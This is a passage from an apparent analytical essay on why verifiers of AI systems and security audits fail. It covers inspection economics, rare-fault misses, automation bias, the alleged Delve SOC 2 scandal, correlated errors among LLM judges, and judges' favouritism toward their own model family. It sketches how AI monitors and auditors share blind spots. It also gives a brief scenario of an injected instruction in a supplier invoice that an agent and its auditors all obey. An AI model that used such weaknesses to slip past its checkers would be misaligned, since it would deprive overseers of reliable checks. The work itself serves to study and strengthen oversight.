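With the baseline values of q = 5% and L = $20 million, qL is $1 million. If looking costs $200,000, the threshold is 20%. (All of these figures are invented.) If only one system in ten is faulty, not looking costs the verifier $100,000 on average, half as much as looking. A verifier that cares only about money therefore passes every system, and a tenth of its passes are false.

The threshold is higher if the verifier sometimes misses faults when it looks. If it finds 80% of them, like the diligent verifier in the example with 100 systems, looking is worthwhile only when the fault rate is above 25%. The threshold also rises with the cost of the work. If a verifier had to pay for the roughly $400,000 of computing that METR's investigators used at OpenAI, the fault rate would have to be above 40%. If looking costs more than qL, it isn't worthwhile even when every system is faulty.

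The fault rate also depends on what auditees do. Suppose an auditee can take a shortcut, such as skipping a safety test to release a model sooner. It gains G if the verifier misses the shortcut and loses F if the verifier catches it. If the verifier looks with probability p, the shortcut is worth (1 − p) × G − p × F on average. This is zero when

p = G / (G + F)

If the verifier always looked, no auditee would take the shortcut, and the money spent on looking would be wasted. If it never looked, every auditee would take the shortcut, and looking would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the verifier looks just often enough to make auditees indifferent about taking the shortcut, and they take it just often enough to make the verifier indifferent about looking. With G = $3 million and F = $7 million, the verifier looks at 30% of systems,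 and 20% of systems are faulty.

If F, the penalty on auditees, rises from $7 million to $27 million, the verifier looks at only 10% of systems, and the fault rate stays at 20%. The larger penalty at first deters some auditees from taking the shortcut. The verifier then has less to find and looks less often, which makes the shortcut attractive again, until the fault rate returns to 20%. Customers end up worse off because more of the faulty systems pass.

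| Situation | Systems the verifier looks at | Faulty systems | Faulty among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = $3 million, F = $7 million | 30% | 20% | 14.9% |
| F raised to $27 million | 10% | 20% | 18.4% |
| F = $7 million, with the cost of looking halved or q doubled | 30% | 10% | 7.2% |

Real people don't follow the model exactly. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested it in a laboratory experiment where some participants could steal money and others could pay to inspect them. As the model predicts, inspectors inspected less when the punishment was severe. Thefts also fell, which the model doesn't predict. The model also assumes that auditees know how often the verifier inspects and that their faults are deliberate, but many faults in AI systems are accidents that the developer would want to know about.

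Penalties on AI companies can therefore still be useful, but they give the verifier no reason of its own to work harder. How hard the verifier works depends on how much effort and money checking takes, how likely it is to be caught doing lax work, and what it would lose if caught.

A real verifier also has to guess the fault rate, and it learns about faults mostly by looking for them. If it rarely looks, it will find few faults, and it may then conclude that faults are rare and look even less.

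### The verifier's dilemma

Researchers found the same problem in blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many participants. Some of them, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions and collect a reward. Each miner is supposed to check the previous block before building on it, but checking is unpaid and takes time away from competing for the next block.

Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena (2015) named this the "verifier's dilemma" in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*. They were particularly concerned with Ethereum, a blockchain whose transactions can contain whole programs. An attacker can insert a program that takes a long time to check, so miners must either check it and fall behind or skip it and risk accepting a false result. They proposed limiting the computation each step requires. This lowers c in the inspection game, so miners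 save very little by skipping the check.

Bitcoin miners failed in this way on 4 July 2015. Shortly after a rule change, one miner produced an invalid block, and others built several more blocks on top of it. According to the warning on bitcoin.org, miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were not fully checking blocks, and miners lost more than $50,000 of income. These miners faced a high q, because the network was bound to reject an invalid chain, and they bore the loss. They skipped the check anyway, presumably because invalid blocks were so rare that checking each one seemed wasteful.

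Having many verifiers can make it more likely that nobody looks, because each can hope that another will do the work. Suppose 40% of systems are faulty, twice the threshold in the invented example, so a single verifier would always look. Now suppose several verifiers share responsibility for a system, and a fault reported by any of them saves the rest from exposure. Looking then matters to each verifier only if none of the others has looked. With two verifiers, in equilibrium each looks half the time, and nobody looks 25% of the time. With five, each looks only 16% of the time, and nobody looks 42% of the time.

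An AI company that announces four outside assessors may get less than four times the scrutiny, because each may assume that another is covering the same subject. OpenAI reduces this problem by assigning each of its assessors a different subject, but this also leaves each subject with a single assessor.

### Looking without seeing

Verifiers who want to find faults also miss more of them when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one. The miss rate rose to 30% when only one image in a hundred contained a target, because participants had become used to finding nothing and gave up sooner.

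Some of these misses may have been accidental key presses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Later work found that the effect persisted with harder images, and it also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

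We can't assume these percentages hold for AI evaluation, where much of the work is reading transcripts and code. But an evaluator who reads hundreds of harmless transcripts in search of one deceptive act is in much the same position as the radiologists. A low fault rate weakens the incentive to look, as in the inspection game, and also makes evaluators more likely to miss a fault when they do look. Planting known faults in the material, as Evans and her colleagues did for measurement, may help keep reviewers alert.

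People also tend to trust automated help over their own judgement. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid failed to warn them, they noticed the problem only 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same problems 97% of the time.

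Experience only partly protects people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an assessment of each image that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the assessments wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the assessment was right and 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. They could all see the images themselves. An AI evaluator who asks another model to summarise a large body of evidence faces the same temptation to rely on the answer provided, usually with much less time to check the originals.

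### How often people approve what AI agents do

The most common check on an AI agent is a request for permission. A coding agent, for example, may ask its user for approval before it deletes a file or runs a command. The agent is the auditee, and the user is both verifier and relying party.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. It took this as a sign that users were getting fatigued and no longer paying attention to what they approved, and built an automated classifier that could take over many of the decisions. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

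An approval rate of 93% doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A careful user refuses 18 of the dangerous requests and 52 harmless ones that seem unnecessary. An inattentive user refuses 70 at random. Both approve 93%, but the careful user approves 2 dangerous requests, while the inattentive user approves about 19 on average. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which requests were dangerous. It would also help to know how long users spend on each request, since nobody can assess a long command in half a second.

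Experienced users are less likely to make an AI agent ask before it acts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They may have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something went wrong, or they may have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction. The experienced group also probably excludes most people who disliked the tool, since they would have stopped using it much earlier.

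Approval of AI-written code is similarly ambiguous. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 proposed changes that developers had produced with Claude Code for 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84% of them and merged a little over half of those without further changes. They accepted 91% of comparable changes written by people, so they were, if anything, stricter with the agent, and the high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that they were rubber-stamping its work.

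Sonar's *State of Code* survey, published in January 2026, gives more direct evidence about effort. Almost all of the more than 1,000 developers surveyed said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it profits from concern about unchecked code, and developers may describe their habits inaccurately. Still, people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true share who always check may well be lower.

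### Low-cost security audits

Professional auditors have licences and legal duties, but market pressure can reduce their effort too. The clearest recent example comes from SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, in which a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) gives an opinion on how well a company protects the data it handles for its customers. Large customers often demand a report before buying, so many AI start-ups need one. The report covers data security, not whether an AI model behaves safely.

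A SOC 2 engagement is supposed to provide as much assurance as an audit of financial statements, according to Amy Pawlicki of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. But dozens of software vendors now offer to get companies through the process in weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so they steer clients to networks of accountants, often small firms and sometimes with overseas operations. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, from February 2026, describes intense fee pressure on middle-market firms and a risk that a few accountants will sign very large numbers of reports.

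Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from certain providers would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with cheap providers, so he has an interest in criticizing them. The vendors reply that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient, and they are partly right. Software that collects evidence directly from a client's systems saves accountants from sorting through dozens of screenshots. Because this makes checking easier, it should lead to more checking. It becomes a problem when the software supplies the conclusion as well as the evidence.

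An accounting firm has little incentive to put effort into a very cheap audit. Suppose a proper examination of a small start-up costs the firm $10,000 in staff time, and exposure of a false pass would cost it $500,000. If the chance of exposure, q, is only 1%, passing a client without looking has an expected cost of at most $5,000, so the firm saves money by not looking even if every client is faulty. These figures are invented, but a small firm with little reputation, whose reports few people read closely, may well be in this position.

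### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 to sell compliance software. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* recounts that Delve joined the start-up programme Y Combinator the following winter and promised to use AI to get companies through compliance in days. In July 2025 it raised $32 million. Its customers included well-known AI start-ups such as Lovable and Cluely.

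In late December 2025, an anonymous email told several hundred of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik wrote to clients that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but that the claims about the audits were false. In March 2026, a person or group using the name DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, published a long analysis of the leaked files. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the group as anonymous former customers who had compared notes.

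DeepDelver's analysis found the same sentence about scanning devices for security threats in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The figure is most widely repeated as a broader claim, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. Other passages, including one with a grammatical mistake, appeared almost as often. These sentences came from the section where a company describes its own systems. Shared wording there is suspicious because the companies' systems presumably differed, but companies that start from the same template will naturally share some sentences.

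The group's findings about the auditors' part of the reports are more serious. The files included 259 Type II reports, which require the auditor to test whether security measures worked over a period of months. DeepDelver alleges that all 259 contained the same tests and conclusions. Every one stated that the company had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles, so the auditor could not test how it communicated such changes. Every one also answered a question about cybersecurity insurance with an irrelevant remark that no cyber incidents had occurred, and the remark had a word missing.

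Even if each start-up independently had a 95% chance of keeping its key staff without significant change during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million. If the files are authentic, it is very hard to believe that anyone examined each company before writing this conclusion.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict and test results, even though the client had not yet supplied a signature, a description of its business or a diagram of its systems. The group alleges that Delve wrote these conclusions itself and that accounting firms signed them without independent testing. It also accuses Delve of giving clients invented board minutes and other ready-made evidence, and of publishing web pages that listed security measures the clients had never adopted.

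The group's account of its own purchase suggests that little money was available for checking. Delve first asked for $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go elsewhere. That price was to include a SOC 2 report, certification under the security standard ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if all $6,000 had gone on the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The customer says it received an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

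The authors admit that they adopted policies they knew to be inaccurate because correcting them would have taken a week, and that they kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective customer false answers about their security. They also write that many large companies never opened the report and ticked a box. Other buyers asked to see the evidence, and the authors lost some of those deals. A buyer that files the report unread lowers the auditor's q, because that buyer will never notice that an answer about insurance has nothing to do with insurance.

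### Delve's reply and the profession's response

Delve denies the allegations. It says independent auditors issue the final opinions and the alleged pre-filled evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In April, Kaushik said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. He said the posts mixed fabrication, selective screenshots and data taken out of context. He apologised to customers, said the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered free repeat audits from a new network of auditors. By then Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve, as the Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports.

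Some of this defence is compatible with the leaked files. The reports were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have replaced placeholder conclusions with real ones before signing. The templates argument works quite well for the companies' descriptions of themselves, but much less well for test results, which can't be known until the tests are run. Kaushik's claim about the source's motives, even if true, has no bearing on whether the reports are genuine. He acknowledged in a December email that a public document had contained links to draft reports, though he did not say that outsiders could open the reports themselves. Delve's offer of new audits is not an admission of fraud, but the company would have had less need to make it if it were confident in the old ones.

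In May 2026 Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers, still described the claims as disputed and the situation as unfolding. It said such practices were probably not the norm, but acknowledged that nobody could tell how common they were. The decisive evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which should record what they tested, when and for whom. An anonymous customer can't demand those papers, but a state accountancy board or a court could.

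The AICPA has responded to the practice without ruling on Delve. Pawlicki spoke in April of vendors "allegedly" promising clean opinions and drafting standard reports for accountants who had done no work. She said licensed accountants who took part should expect to fail parts of their peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. Accountants outside the peer review system, and people who falsely claimed to be CPAs, would be breaking state law if they signed fraudulent reports. Ethics guidance described in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns accountants about contracts that give a software vendor control over their judgement, income or access to evidence. Accountants who get most of their clients from one vendor depend on that vendor much as other auditors depend on a large client.

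In a May 2026 alert, the AICPA told peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as an unreasonably short timetable, may compare several engagements, often about five, to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Engagements that a firm hasn't tailored to each client fail to meet professional standards. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices early in the process. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which reports these measures, doesn't name Delve or its auditors.

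A copied report can look reasonable on its own, and a customer normally sees only one, so comparing reports across customers is a sensible test for copying. But a firm could hide the copying by having a language model reword each report. A reviewer would then need records of the work itself, such as the evidence the auditor requested, the questions it asked the client and the hours its staff recorded.

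## When verifiers share the same blind spots

Two verifiers can both be honest, careful and free of ties to the auditee, and still pass the same faulty system because both find the same faults hard to see. A second opinion is then worth less than it appears. Comparing reports can reveal copied security audits, but it won't expose this problem, because neither verifier copied anything.

### How often two checkers miss the same fault

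If checkers A and B miss a fault independently, with probabilities p_A and p_B, then both miss it with probability p_A × p_B. Two such checkers who each miss 10% of faults would both miss only 1%.

To allow for shared blind spots, record each checker's result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of these two numbers is the gap between the real chance of a joint miss and the chance under independence:

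covariance = P(both miss) − p_A p_B

The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A number that equals 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose two verifiers each miss 10% of errors, and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.44, which is close to what researchers have measured among AI judges. The chance that both miss the same error is then 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%, five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

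The difference matters most when a verifier follows the developer's own tests. Suppose a system had 1,000 faults during development and the developer's tests missed 100 of them. Two verifiers might each catch 90% of a random sample of all 1,000 faults. Of the 100 that the developer missed, a verifier whose misses are independent of the developer's would catch 90, while one whose misses correlate with the developer's at ρ = 0.44 would catch only about 50. A verifier's overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. Its success rate on faults the developer missed is the useful measure. Those faults are hard to collect because the developer doesn't know about them, but past incidents can supply some.

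The formula also works when the checkers differ in skill. If the developer misses 20% of faults and the verifier misses 10%, both will miss the same 2% of faults when their misses are independent, and the same 7.3% when ρ = 0.44.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, with a backup procedure if the programs disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

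In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed some of the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

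Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, and on some cases eight failed at once. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports 1,255 cases on which at least two programs failed, compared with 127 expected if failures were independent.

Programmers can make the same mistake without sharing any code, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked their student programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already worked out a theory explaining such shared mistakes in 1985, and it applies equally to verifiers.

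In an invented set of 100 faults, 90 are easy and 10 are hard. Each checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Two checkers who work entirely separately will both miss 0.25% of the easy faults and about 30% of the hard ones. Together they miss 3.25% of all faults, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates, and their misses have a correlation of 0.25. In general, if each checker has an overall miss rate of p, the chance that both miss a fault exceeds p² by the variance in miss rate from fault to fault.

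The same blog post describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Among the Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 426 of the million cases, against 6 expected. The figures for Rust were almost identical, and for Python they were 424 against 57. Since the totals hardly differed between languages, the shared mistakes probably came from how the agents understood the problem rather than from the language they used.

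The agents' programs seem to have failed much less often than the students', so the comparison doesn't show that AI programmers are worse. But the agents' remaining mistakes overlapped heavily. Their joint failures were about 70 times the expected number in Pascal and Rust and about 7 times in Python, compared with about 10 times for the students.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Many developers and evaluators use one language model to grade the output of another, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Because any single judge has its own biases, some combine the verdicts of a panel. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), an early proposal for such panels, used three models from Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic. The idea rests on an 18th-century result by the Marquis de Condorcet. If voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be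 right as the number of voters grows.

Survey statisticians have a way to measure how far a real panel falls short of this. If n checkers each miss a fault with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average result is

(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent checkers would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers whose average would be just as steady:

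effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent opinions. The table gives more values for checkers who each miss 10% of faults.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that two checkers both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches | Independent opinions in a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
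| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 3.5 |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 1.0 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

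The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made independent errors at the same rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong, which matters when a report cites the agreement of several models as evidence.

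The result held up when Kohli changed the task. On two other sets of language questions, the panel amounted to 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges amounted to 1.99 votes. The best single judge beat the panel on all three of these tasks, but identifying that judge requires knowing the right answers. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

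Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, but Claude and Gemini, from rival companies, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven that remained amounted to 1.93 votes. *JudgeMoE* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. A panel with one judge from each of three families did worse than a panel with two Google models and one from Alibaba. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers had picked the second panel based on an earlier study.

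Ambiguity in Kohli's sentence pairs probably explains part of the correlation, since nine models that all disagree with the most common human answer may have a reasonable reading of their own. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the RewardBench results because that benchmark has fixed answers.

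Kohli also estimated that human panels have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same questions. This comparison is biased in favor of people, because the calculation drew ten labels at random for each question rather than tracking the same ten people across questions, so it could not detect blind spots that particular people share.

### Whether more checkers would help

Some faults might get past every checker of a certain kind. Suppose several AI auditors run on the same model as the agent they are checking, and an attacker writes an instruction that this model always obeys and hides it in a supplier's invoice. The agent and every auditor will obey it.

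Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe such cases with a common-shock model borrowed from reliability engineering, as part of a wider scheme for grading an auditor's independence. Let γ be the share of faults that defeat every checker with the shared component. Each checker misses any other fault independently, with probability r. The chance that all k checkers miss a fault is then

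γ + (1 − γ) × r^k

Each additional checker shrinks the second term, but none of them affects γ, which is a floor under the miss rate.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the floor, the share of faults that every checker misses, by assuming that auditors' errors are as closely correlated as those of Kohli's judges. If nine judges amount to exactly two effective votes, the correlation ρ is 0.4375. If each checker also misses 10% of faults, then all of them miss the same 4.6% (γ), and each independently misses 5.6% of the rest (r). Two checkers then miss 4.94% of faults together and nine miss 4.64%, so the seven extra checkers reduce the share missed by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer and a single verifier whose misses were independent would together miss only 1%. Such a verifier may not exist, because even people and programs that have nothing in common with a system tend to find the same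 faults hard.

By this estimate, 46% of the faults that each checker misses are missed by all of them. The equivalent figure expected for diverse electronic systems under an international safety standard is between 0.5% and 5%.

Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that data on pairs of checkers set only an upper limit on the floor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this. Such data show how hard faults are to find on average and how much that difficulty varies. The common-shock model attributes all the variation to a group of faults that nobody can find, and treats the rest as equally easy. But difficulty could also vary smoothly, with many faults that are fairly hard to find and none that is impossible. Both accounts would give the same results for one checker and for two, and their results would differ only when a third is added.

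| Number of checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a common shock | Missed by all, with smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | practically 0 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If difficulty varies smoothly, there is no floor, and additional checkers keep helping, though slowly. Nine such checkers do about as well as two independent ones.

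Kohli reports how often all nine judges were wrong, which allows a rough test of the two accounts. The judges' average error rate on the main task was 32.5%. With a correlation of 0.391, the common-shock model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 16% of the questions and all nine right on about 12%. A model with smoothly varying difficulty (a beta distribution, as in the table) predicts about 5% and 29%. The actual figures were 5.1% and 29.0%. Smoothly varying difficulty therefore fits far better on these questions, and any floor can be no higher than about 5%.

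The test used questions about language and judges from several companies. If auditors were built on one model and faced a deliberate attack, their failures might well be closer to a common shock. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to find out by planting known faults in AI agents and checking them with panels of at least three auditors. Distinguishing a true floor of 1% from no floor would take tens of thousands of faults, because three checkers would together miss 3.33% of faults in the first case and 3.20% in the second.

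Until someone runs such an experiment, a buyer who already has several similar checkers would do better to pay for a different kind of check than for another similar one. This is the right choice if there is a floor, and the buyer loses little if there isn't.

### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Nine judges are a small sample. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared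 with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5.

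Models would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the leaderboard will mark both as mistaken. That would make accurate models in particular look alike, but it probably couldn't explain most of a gap as wide as 60% against 33%.

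In the same study, Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which applicants need just one favourable verdict. Each employer uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer instead used a model picked at random from the study's pool, about 20% got none. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% are not all mistakes. But because the models' rankings were correlated, applying to 20 employers gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

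*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure of similarity. The measure starts from the agreement between two models' answers and subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

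Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers did not establish a cause. Developers may be using much the same data and methods, or good models may have eliminated the mistakes that made them different.

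Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these measurements. If the trend has continued, today's frontier models share even more blind spots. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so it may still be a better checker than a weaker one. But its advantage will be smallest on the mistakes of the strongest competing models, which most need checking.

### AI judges that favour their own relatives

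Correlated errors can also bias a judge towards models like itself. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company. Judges also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is different.

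Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all the judges, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and a clear link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Excluding a model from grading its own work is not enough, because a similar outside model has some of the same bias.

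Favouritism is hard to measure because a family of models may win more often by being better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed that one common measure mostly reflects quality. They instead compared the verdicts that judges from inside and outside a family gave on that family's answers. Both groups judged the same answers, so quality can't account for the difference. In a test with four families of openly available models and 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers, every family did better with judges from its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

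Controlling for how likely the judge itself would have been to produce the text reduced the link between shared family and a favourable verdict by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that familiarity causes the bias. Answer order was an even larger problem, and it had nothing to do with family. When they presented the same two answers in the opposite order, the verdict changed 55% of the time. The four families are fairly old, and better judges may be more consistent.

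A few percentage points can decide close cases. Suppose a sound system and a faulty one from the same developer both score near the pass mark. A judge from that developer's model family is slightly more lenient with both, but only the faulty system gets a pass it should not have received. Using a panel doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose its members. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that weighted each family equally. An auditee with a say in which models grade its system could influence the result without bribing anyone.

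Even an honest model may fail to recognise behaviour as odd when it resembles its own. METR's investigators ran this risk at OpenAI when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a group of agents that included the same model.

### How human verifiers converge

People share methods, even though they don't run on a shared model. The students in the 27-program experiment attended two universities on opposite sides of the United States, yet they struggled with the same parts of the problem. AI evaluators have more in common than those students did, because they work in a small field and often have ties to the same few companies.

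Evaluators can share a blind spot when they all rely on the same popular benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions. Suppose ten evaluators use only a benchmark that covers 80% of the ways in which a model could be dangerous. None of them will find a fault in the other 20%, however carefully they work. They will find even less if the developer has already run the benchmark and fixed the faults it detects.

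Shared software can mislead evaluators in the same way. If a widely used testing tool cuts a model off too early, everyone who uses it will underestimate what the model can do, and their matching results will look like confirmation. Evaluators who learned the subject from the same papers and colleagues will also tend to worry about the same dangers. Researchers have measured these effects much less thoroughly among AI evaluators than among AI models, so nobody can give a reliable ρ for two evaluation organisations.

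Shared methods also have advantages. Common tests let a customer compare two systems, and a common standard such as AEF-1 can stop a verifier from doing too little. If every evaluator invented its own tests, we would lose both benefits. A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to run a common core of tests and spend the rest of their time on methods they choose themselves, which the Frontier Model Forum calls robustness work. Keeping some of those methods private until the evaluation is over would prevent the developer from fixing only the problems those methods detect.

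Combining people with AI checkers should help, because their blind spots probably differ more than those of two language models do. It helps more when the person examines the evidence before seeing the model's findings, because someone who starts from the model's summary will usually miss whatever it left out.

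## How verifiers and auditees collude

Colluding verifiers and auditees coordinate on a false pass, which requires each side to do something for the other. A captured verifier may soften its report without any such exchange, or even any encouragement, because it is afraid of losing a client. Verifiers with shared blind spots issue a false pass because none of them sees the fault.

An auditee may pay a verifier to hide a fault the verifier has already found, or pay it in advance not to look, so that no record of the fault exists. Economic models of collusion normally cover only payments to hide faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) also covers payments not to look.

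### Tirole's model of side payments

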